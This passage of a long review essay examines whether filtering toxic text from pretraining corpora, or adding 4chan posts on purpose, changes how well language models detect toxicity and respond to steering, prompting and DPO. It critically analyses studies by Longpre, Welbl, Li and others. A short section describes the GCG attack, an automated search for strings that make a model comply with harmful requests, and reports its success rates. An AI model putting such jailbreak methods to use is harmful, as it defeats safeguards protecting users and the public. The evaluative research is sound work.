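The ITI results are some evidence against this interpretation. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so pushing a model towards popular belief should have made its answers less truthful. But Li, Patel and colleagues took their directions from TruthfulQA itself, where true answers often reject the assumption behind a question. The directions may partly represent scepticism, which would help on this test whether or not the model had learnt the relevant facts. A better test would use questions where the popular answer is sometimes true and sometimes false, with the same wording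 and tone in both cases.

### How often a fact must appear

Like the toy networks, a language model has to learn a fact before it can recognise a false version of it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues measured how much text this takes in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied relations such as that between a musician and an instrument, and tested whether a single linear formula,

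*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

could turn the activation *s* for any subject into the activation *o* from which the model predicts the answer. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activation, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The share of edits that succeeded is the relation's *causality* score.

Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together at least about 1,000 times per pair on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that count early or late in pretraining. The correlation between co-occurrence counts and causality was 0.82.

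A model can also recall facts whose frequency is well below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples. But the causality score was 44%. Frequency therefore seems to affect how easily researchers can edit a fact through a linear formula, as well as whether the model has learnt it.

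These results are observational, since the researchers didn't add or remove any text, and they concern individual relations, not truth itself. The counts also don't separate true statements from false ones. "Sydney" and "Australia" appear together both in a page that calls Sydney the capital and in one that corrects the mistake. More text also may not make knowledge more robust. Haller and colleagues used how predictable a statement's wording was as a rough measure of coverage, and found that knowledge of better-covered topics was no more robust when they altered the statements.

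If the thresholds are causal, the main risk of a filter may be removing true text by mistake. Suppose the pairs in a relation appear together 1,500 times on average in OLMo-7B's corpus, and a strict filter discards 40% of the pages that mention them. The average would fall to 900, below the threshold, even if most of the discarded pages were accurate.

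## Removing toxic text from web corpora

The main comparisons of models trained with and without toxic web text date from 2021 and 2023. The models had about 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. None of the researchers measured truthfulness, but between them they examined the base model's output, its ability to detect toxicity and, in one study, how well later steering controlled its output.

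### One corpus at several thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on two corpora. One was C4, a cleaned scrape of the web from 2019, and the other was the Pile, which combines 22 sources including books, code and academic papers. They scored each document's toxicity with Perspective API and removed documents that scored above a threshold, testing five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents and so raises the toxic share of the rest.

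To measure toxic output, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. The rates look high because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. The model trained on all of C4 had a rate of 41.8% on harmless prompts, which would mean that about 2% of single continuations were toxic if every prompt carried the same risk. To measure how well the models identified toxic text, the researchers fine-tuned each one on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and tested it on new examples. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on about 30 datasets.

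The table gives the results for C4, as average changes from the model trained on the whole corpus:

| Documents removed | Corpus kept | Toxic output | Identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
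| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering made the base model much less toxic, as both the exposure hypothesis and its rival predict. It also made the model worse at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples, but the loss was small except at the strictest threshold. Most of the loss at that threshold came from DynaHate, a test designed to be hard for classifiers. Scores on its two rounds fell by about 7 and 9 points, and scores on the other two tests fell by less than 2. On the Pile, the strictest filter removed a similar share of the text but lowered toxicity identification by only 2.7%.

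The smaller differences could be chance, because the researchers trained only one model on most corpora. They report two sets of scores for full C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The two sets have almost equal averages, though, so the gain from the inverse filter and the loss at the strictest threshold are about the same with either set as the baseline.

Longpre and colleagues recommended inverse filters for developers who need a model to identify toxicity. They also suggested prioritizing identification over clean output during pretraining, since later methods can reduce toxic output. This advice applies the exposure hypothesis, but they didn't test whether those later methods work better on a model that has seen more toxic text.

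The question-answering results are the closest to a measure of truthfulness, but they are a weak one. Many of the datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, so they partly test reading, and none targets common misconceptions. Scores on biomedical questions fell by 3% when the filter removed only 5% of the documents, possibly because those documents included pages about health.

### Quality filters have the opposite effect

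Longpre and colleagues separately tested a quality filter, using a classifier that Google had built for its PaLM and GLaM models. Like GPT-3's filter, the classifier rates documents by their resemblance to a reference collection. Its high scores mean low quality.

| Documents removed from C4 | Corpus kept | Toxic output | Identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality (above 0.975) | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
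| Above 0.95 | 84% | +10.4% | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Above 0.7 | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality (inverse) | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

Removing low-quality text made the models *more* toxic, probably because quality filters remove a smaller share of toxic text than of other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two such filters and ran them on sentences from Common Crawl, the web archive behind C4. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but kept at least 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. The filter based on pages recommended by Reddit users removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of the flagged ones. The proportion of flagged sentences therefore rose by at least 6% with the Wikipedia filter and by about a quarter with the Reddit one.

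Books also help explain this. They have the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, because many contain strong language and sex scenes, but they are also well edited and score high on quality.

This can't be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output. That removal lowered identification by 0.9%, so more toxic output does not always come with better identification.

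More recent work questions whether quality filters help in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares unfiltered Common Crawl text with several filtered versions, which keep between 13% and about 50% of it. With a large enough model and enough training steps, the unfiltered text gave a lower prediction error than every filtered version. The improvement in question answering that Longpre and colleagues found may therefore occur only in small models with limited training. However, the newer result concerns prediction error and does not show how the text that filters remove affects a model's truthfulness or toxicity.

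### Steering a filtered model

An earlier study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), included a direct test of control. The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and others on filtered versions of it. They set very low thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the Perspective score, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Their copy of C4 had already been filtered using a list of banned words, and only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the "unfiltered" model had seen fairly little toxic text.

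The researchers then applied two more methods to the trained models. One was an output filter, in which a separate classifier checks up to four continuations and the system returns the first that seems harmless, or the least toxic if none does. The other was PPLM, an early steering method that uses a linear probe for toxicity and limits how much the model's predictions change.

The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The first number in each cell is for toxic prompts and the second for harmless ones.

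| Method applied after training | Unfiltered C4 | Filtered at 0.2 | Filtered at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 44 | 63 / 28 | 41 / 17 |
| Steering (PPLM) | 76 / 25 | – | 37 / 9 |
| Output filter | 31 / 5 | 16 / 2 | 8 / 1 |

With the same steering, the filtered model ended up far less toxic than the unfiltered one. Steering reduced toxic output by a similar proportion in both, by 43% and 47% on harmless prompts. The probe that guided the steering was slightly less accurate on the filtered model, with an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.78. The filtered model had therefore lost some ability to detect toxicity, but it was not noticeably harder to control, as the rival view predicts it would be.

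The comparison does not hold the model's general performance equal, though. The strictest filter raised the model's prediction error to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of its size, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The filter at 0.2 did much less harm, raising the loss on the least toxic documents only from 2.30 to 2.33, and it roughly halved toxic output when combined with the output filter. But the output filter relies on a separate classifier, so this result doesn't show whether the model's own direction for toxicity was any worse. Welbl and colleagues did not report steering results for the milder filter, which would have been the fairer test.

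They also checked the automatic scores against human judgement. At least three people rated each continuation in a sample from every model. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic ones, so the filters did reduce toxicity. But when continuations from the most heavily treated models scored above 0.75, the raters found most of them harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest-filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. The automatic scores therefore exaggerate the toxicity that remains after filtering, and the filtered models' real advantage is probably larger than the table shows.

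The same bias affected what the models learnt. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss for female actors more. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model best predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened predictions of these sentences the most. Filtering also worsened predictions of tweets in African American English more than predictions of tweets in White-aligned English.

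### What else the filters remove

Audits of the filters help explain these losses. The word list that Google applied to the original C4 was originally written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Google's filter removed every document that contained any word on the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recovered the excluded documents and sorted a sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

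They also estimated the dialect of each document. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. A model trained on the filtered corpus would therefore be trained on fewer factual documents about subjects such as sexual health and same-sex marriage, which could make its answers about them less reliable.

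Toxicity filters also differ in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied two word lists and three toxicity classifiers to sentences that mention named people. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a second classifier flagged 2,155, and a third, which the developers of the Dolma corpus had used, flagged 2,649. The second classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the third did. One word list mostly caught pornography, and the other mostly caught racist and misogynist terms, along with innocent uses of "slave" and "married to". Two corpora filtered for toxicity can therefore contain quite different kinds of offensive text.

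All five filters removed mentions of Western women at least as often as mentions of Western men. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of the women and 2.3% of mentions of the men. This is partly because pornographic actors were the largest occupational group among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check text while an AI system is in use. They found that, among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, it shows which filter was responsible more than how often filtering removes mentions of transgender people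 from web text.

The researchers also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. This isn't an estimate of the filters' error rate on the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students' reasons are more informative, since they often saw a case on both sides:

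| Subject | Harm from keeping | Harm from removing |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Presents people as goods (41) | Makes sex workers invisible (22) |
| Race | Racial objectification (32) | Loses representation of a group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Loses a political viewpoint (54) |
| Risk | Encourages risky behaviour (35) | Loses practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination (14) | Loses first-person testimony (16) |

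The numbers in the table are counts of sentences. One sentence under "practical information" describes how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The Dolma classifier had flagged this sentence, and one student objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information. The table does not list falsity as a reason for removing a sentence. For example, the students counted a partisan claim about the motives behind American asylum policy as a viewpoint worth keeping, without considering whether it was accurate.

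A filter needs some way to tell harmful pages from pages that discuss harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into safe, toxic, and "topical", which covers neutral discussion of a harmful subject. A page that promotes self-harm is toxic, while a guide to preventing suicide is topical. GPT-4o classified pages from Common Crawl, C4 and the newer FineWeb. Toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of these corpora, and topical pages 3.4% to 10.6%. A filter that confuses the two could easily remove more useful pages than harmful ones.

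Mendu and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. It missed so many partly because its developers trained it on comments from online forums, while the test included long pages and harms such as fraud. GPT-4o, given detailed instructions, did better overall, with a recall of 0.79.

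The category relevant to falsehood is "ideological harm", which includes health disinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalisation. GPT-4o's recall in this category was only 0.57. The test included just 50 such pages, but the result suggests that misinformation is harder to filter than most kinds of toxic text, even for a model that can understand what a page claims.

### Why the loss of detection is hard to interpret

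The audits show that a toxicity filter changes the topics, dialects and number of different documents a model sees, as well as the amount of toxic text. If the model then gets worse at identifying toxicity, any of these changes could be the cause. This makes it hard to use removal studies to test the exposure hypothesis.

Suppose a filter removes most pages that mention gay people. The corpus will then contain fewer insults that use the word "gay", but also fewer wedding announcements and news reports that use it. A model trained on this corpus may misclassify a news report as an insult because it had few harmless examples of the word. Adding insults back to the corpus would not be the best way to improve its detection.

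The amount of data alone does not seem to explain the losses. Longpre and colleagues list the same number of training steps for all their large models, which works out at about 185 billion tokens each. Models given a smaller corpus therefore trained for just as long, but on fewer different documents, probably with more repetition. Although the strictest quality filter removed more than half of C4, toxicity identification improved by 1.8%.

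The kind of text matters more. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile without regard to toxicity. Setting some of these results beside those of the toxicity filter on the same corpus gives:

| Removed from the Pile | Share removed | Toxic output | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Pages recommended on Reddit | 7% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
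| Common Crawl | 27% | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity scores above 0.7 | 9% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Toxicity scores above 0.5 | 19% | −26.7% | −1.6% |

Removing books harmed toxicity identification about as much as removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.7, but reduced toxic output by only a third as much. If identification depended only on how much toxic text a model had seen, the toxicity filter should have harmed it far more. Varied writing about people seems to help identification too. This evidence is limited because books and web pages are also the most toxic sources in the Pile, and the differences in identification are small given that they come from single training runs.

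A better experiment would compare a corpus without its toxic documents to one without an equal number of harmless documents on the same topics, in the same dialects and of similar length. None of these studies included that control. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which proposes another way to reduce toxicity during training, partly controls for this by replacing each example removed from its filtered corpora with clean text, which keeps the amount of data constant but not the topics or dialects. Another option is to hold the clean text fixed and add toxic text, as Li and colleagues did with posts from 4chan.

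Results from filtering other kinds of text may not apply to toxic text. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could still recognise it almost as well as the classifier that had filtered it out. They point out that medical text is easier to recognise than toxic text, because medical words are unfamiliar to such a model, whereas toxic and harmless text often use the same words. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) likewise contrasts the lasting effect of filtering out dangerous biology with the mixed results of filtering out toxic text.

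### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell how much toxic text a current model was trained on. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found that disclosure had declined. After criticism of web corpora in 2021, several developers published their filters and data, but recent reports tend to be vague. Google's Gemma report, for instance, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for harmful or low-quality content. Without the classifier and its threshold, a reader can't tell whether such a filter removed 1% of the corpus or 40%. The open projects Olmo 3 and Apertus are more specific, disclosing details such as their banned-word rule and 5% cutoff.

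Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its abstract describes the tokens as diverse, curated and high-quality, which doesn't establish whether toxic text was filtered out. In the main safety results, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates depend on both pretraining data and post-training, so they can't show what any filter contributed.

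*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard "data safety report card" to fill this gap. It would show how safety scores are distributed across a sample of the corpus and how many phrases from each category of harm occur per million tokens. Researchers could then at least compare models by their exposure to toxic text.

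## Adding toxic forum text on purpose

Removing toxic documents also removes topics, dialects and harmless text, so the effects are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues instead kept the clean text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. This is the main experiment in favour of the exposure hypothesis, because it measures the base model's output, its detection of toxicity and the effect of several control methods.

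### The corpora and the models

The clean text was about 20 billion tokens of C4, the filtered web scrape that Longpre and colleagues also used. The researchers added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, which brought the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The posts came from an archive covering three and a half years of the forum's "politically incorrect" board. The researchers trained two models with different random seeds on each of the six mixtures. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

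The models were versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with nominally one billion parameters. Li and colleagues describe it as having 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and activations of 1,024 numbers. A transformer with those dimensions would normally have fewer than half a billion parameters, so either the description is wrong or the models were smaller than one billion parameters.

Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, so a lack of clean text can't explain any harm. But the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total. To check whether this affected general knowledge, the researchers compared checkpoints that had seen the same number of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%. The average over eight other benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. The posts therefore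 did little damage to general ability in these models, which had little of it to begin with.

Mendu and colleagues classified at least 2% of the pages in C4 as toxic, and even a hostile forum like 4chan has plenty of jokes, links and ordinary remarks. So Li and colleagues aren't quite right to treat C4 as almost free of toxic text and 4chan as almost entirely toxic. Because the "clean" model was trained on some toxic text, the experiment can't show what would happen with a model trained on none.

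### Better detection, especially in the best heads

To test detection, the researchers showed each base model four examples and then asked whether a new text was toxic. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, with human ratings. Performance rose steadily with the share of 4chan text.

They also trained linear probes on the model with no 4chan text and the one with 25%. For each attention head, they recorded the activations at the last token of each of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, trained a probe on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the model with 25% 4chan text, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the difference. The interval seems to treat the heads as separate observations, in which case it doesn't show how much the difference would vary across training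 runs.

The exposed model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which Li and colleagues consider more important than average accuracy. ITI, which three of them helped develop for truthfulness, changes only a few heads, 30 out of 384 in this experiment. If a head barely distinguishes toxic from harmless text, the direction computed from it is mostly noise, and pushing along that direction disturbs the output without making it less toxic. A model with 30 good heads can therefore be easy to steer even if the other 354 are useless for steering.

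High probe accuracy on a head doesn't prove that the head influences what the model writes. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) select heads by estimating how far each one is both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. They report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than the methods they compared against. Probe accuracy is apparently a reasonable guide to which heads to steer, but not the best one.

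Li and colleagues also trained probes on a different set of toxic comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the exposed one. Both lists are mostly word fragments, and some of the more recognisable entries are names of groups, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. A direction that responds to any mention of a minority would be a poor tool for reducing abuse, so the higher count is weak evidence that the exposed model's direction is better.

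### Steering with ITI

ITI uses the same formula for toxicity as for truth. For toxicity, the direction for each chosen head is its average activation on harmless texts minus its average activation on toxic texts.

Li and colleagues set the steering strength, α, to 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They measured each method's side effects by how much it raised the model's loss on ordinary web text.

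| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: Real-Toxicity-Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: Real-Toxicity-Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
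| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the exposed model was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, as both hypotheses predict, but it was less toxic at every steering strength. With weak steering on ToxiGen, the exposed model had a toxicity score of 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the clean model, and their losses were almost the same.

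The stronger settings are harder to compare, because the same α can change one model's activations more than the other's. ITI multiplies α by the difference between a head's two average activations and by the spread along that direction, and both may be larger in a model that separates toxic from harmless text more widely. This seems to have happened, since strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the exposed model's by 0.61. With a rise of 0.61, the model typically gives the actual next token only 54% of the probability it gave before. The study's lowest toxicity scores, 2.63 and 7.11, come from this badly impaired model. Li and colleagues describe their result as a new low in toxicity without harm to downstream performance, but the benchmark scores they report are for unsteered models.

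### Comparing the models at equal cost

A fairer comparison is between the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88) and the exposed model with medium steering (loss 2.85), since their losses are similar. The exposed model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 versus 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 versus 13.33).

Drawing straight lines between the three steering strengths gives a rough estimate of each model's score at exactly the same loss:

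| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real-Toxicity-Prompts: clean | Real-Toxicity-Prompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

Adding toxic forum text to pretraining lowers the ToxiGen score by 13 to 18 points in every case. It improves the RealToxicityPrompts score by about 4 points when steering is light and by almost nothing when steering is heavy.

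The steering may fit ToxiGen better. Li and colleagues don't say which texts they used to compute the steering directions, but ToxiGen is the only dataset they describe training head probes on. If they also used ToxiGen to compute the directions, then they chose the heads, fitted the directions and tested the result on one dataset, and they don't mention using separate texts for each step. Even with separate texts, the directions would still suit ToxiGen's subjects and its machine-written style.

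The 4chan posts also match ToxiGen unusually well, since racism, antisemitism and hostility to sexual minorities are common on that board. RealToxicityPrompts covers a wider range of material, so the smaller effect found there is probably a better guide to what steering would achieve in practice.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The other methods don't depend on a direction fitted to ToxiGen. One was a short prompt telling the model to be respectful, unbiased and free of toxic content. With this prompt, both models had a loss of 2.62, and the exposed model was less toxic than the clean one on both tests. On RealToxicityPrompts, the prompt lowered the clean model's score only from 31.15 to 31.00, but the exposed model's from 46.08 to 24.84.

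The prompt worked surprisingly well, given that base models aren't trained to follow instructions. The exposed model may have learnt that its corpus contained two very different kinds of writing, and that a formal, polite opening is unlikely to lead into a 4chan post. That would give developers control without requiring a less entangled direction for toxicity, but the control would depend on the unwanted text being easy to recognise by its style.

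Li and colleagues also tried two common post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, which they took from general instruction and coding datasets. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: Real-Toxicity-Prompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: Real-Toxicity-Prompts | DPO: loss |
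|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

Exposure to 4chan text changed toxicity scores by about two points at most after supervised fine-tuning, but by much more after DPO. With 10% 4chan text, the model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO was less than half the clean model's, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. With 5%, the model was less toxic than the clean model on both tests and had a slightly lower loss.

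The DPO results are the study's best evidence for the exposure hypothesis. The exposed models improved more than the clean one and ended up less toxic, with nearly the same loss. Their advantage was larger on the test unrelated to the probes. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO on the 10% model did slightly better than medium steering, with a much lower loss.

After DPO, the clean model, which was trained on C4, scored only 2.5 and 1.5 points below the untreated base model. The effect may have been so small because the preference training was poorly suited to the task. A preference dataset aimed at toxicity, which Li and colleagues did not try, might reduce the clean model's scores much more and shrink the advantage of exposure to toxic text.

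### When more exposure stops helping

Adding more 4chan text helps only up to a point. With ITI, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the data and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, results were similar at 10% and 15% and worse at 20%.

The researchers chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it had the lowest toxicity after steering on ToxiGen. Selecting the best of several models on the same test used to report the results tends to exaggerate its advantage. But the scores change fairly smoothly from one mixture to the next, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

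Detection kept improving up to 25%, well past the point where control began to worsen, so a model that recognises toxicity better isn't always easier to steer away from it. This may be because the gain from a clearer direction levels off, as it did in the Markov-chain experiment, while the base model's tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. Li and colleagues don't test this or any other explanation, and they advise developers to find the right amount of toxic text by experiment.

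### Adversarial prompts

The study also includes a test of attack success rate. GCG is an automated attack that uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The researchers ran it on 200 requests:

| | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that toxic text in pretraining can make a model more resistant to attacks. The difference between 46% and 38.5% is 15 requests out of 200. With two independent samples of that size, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Li and colleagues do not say how they judged whether an answer was harmful, how long they let the attack search, or whether they ran it against the model with steering switched on.

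The two steered models also differ in how well they write. The exposed model had a loss of 3.23 under strong steering, compared with 2.88 for the clean one, and an impaired model may fail to give a usable harmful answer because it answers everything badly. Medium steering on the exposed model would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers don't report it.

### Whether this settles the question of filtering

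Li and colleagues list among their contributions "a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, but in their conclusion they are more cautious and treat the choice of pretraining data as an empirical question. Their experiment compares an already filtered corpus with one in which a tenth of the text comes from a single notorious forum. But a developer who stopped filtering would get ordinary web text, with a few percent of toxic pages on many subjects.

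The least filtered corpus that Welbl and colleagues tested was C4, the clean baseline in the 4chan experiment. After steering, the model trained on their most strictly filtered version of C4 was much less toxic than the one trained on C4 itself. So removing toxic text from C4 reduced toxicity after steering, and so did adding 4chan posts to it. The effect probably depends on the steering method, the kind of text and how much the change in data degrades the model, though both results would also be possible if C4 happened to contain an amount of toxic text that is unusually bad for control.

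An obvious control is also missing: adding the same amount of text from a friendly forum about gardening or video games. Posts from 4chan bring slang, spelling mistakes, short replies and arguments as well as abuse, so this control would show how much of the benefit comes from toxicity and how much from variety. Variety may matter, since Longpre and colleagues found that removing books from a corpus hurt a model's ability to identify toxic text about as much as a moderate toxicity filter did.

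The result may also not hold for models trained on much more text. A 10% share of 4chan text in these corpora is roughly 2 billion tokens, which would be less than 0.01% of the 23.8 trillion tokens Reflection AI used for its Beam model. If a model needs a certain number of toxic examples, a large web corpus probably contains enough of them even after filtering. If it needs a certain share, the result could still apply. Work on factual relations suggests that the number matters, because those relations became easy to edit once a model had seen them often enough, whether early or late in training. Nobody has tested this for toxicity. Wider networks also have more room for rare features, which should reduce the benefit of making a feature more common.

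### What the automatic scores can miss

All the toxicity scores come from Perspective API, without human ratings to check them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that it scores each text without its context, reads only the first 501 characters, and systematically misses implicit hate speech, which expresses prejudice without insults or slurs.

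The last of these matters most here because ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate. Steering could make a model express the same prejudice in polite language, and the score would fall. The exposed model's score could fall further than the clean model's without an equal fall in prejudice, because a model trained on a lot of 4chan text has more crude vocabulary to lose.

Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs the service, also retrained it without announcing every change. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Comparisons within the study are probably reliable if Li and colleagues scored all their models at about the same time, but their scores can't be reliably compared with those from 2021 or 2023.

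Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but these won't help score a new model's output. A future replication will therefore need a different classifier or human raters. The new method may be an improvement, but it will make any disagreement with the original harder to interpret.

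### Later work on the same question

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Several papers cite the study, some as evidence for more than it tested. Rathi and Radford, for instance, cite it as finding that a model pretrained on less undesired text can be harder to train to refuse properly, but Li and colleagues measured toxic continuations and compliance under attack, and did no refusal training.

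The most substantial response is in *Deep Ignorance*, which reports that filtering works well for dangerous biology. It speculates that exposure may help with tendencies such as toxicity, but not with precise knowledge.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes its findings as in line with the study. Its experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the amount of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones. But many of the added documents show an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it, and 4chan posts offer no such example. The result therefore supports showing a model how to reject bad behaviour, rather than adding bad behaviour alone.

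*IF-GUIDE* is evidence for the opposite approach. This method estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the influence of the worst tokens during training. It reduced toxicity by up to 10 times compared with untreated models, and by up to 3 times compared with methods such as DPO. These results show that developers can greatly reduce toxicity without giving toxic text more influence on a model. The comparison did not include models with added toxic text, so it doesn't show which approach reduces toxicity more.

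Developers might also be able to make the toxicity direction clearer after pretraining. Wang and colleagues fine-tune selected heads to concentrate toxicity in them, aiming to make later steering more precise. They also compute directions from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one not, so that the topic largely cancels out. If this works as well as exposure does, there would be little reason to accept a more toxic base model. Applying the method to both the clean and the exposed versions of Olmo-1B would allow a direct comparison.

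### Whether the result extends to falsehood

Li and colleagues did not measure truthfulness, and they leave other properties to future work. Their models could have provided some evidence, since the "politically incorrect" board is full of conspiracy theories as well as abuse. Testing the models on common misconceptions, with and without ITI for truth, would have taken little compute compared with pretraining them.

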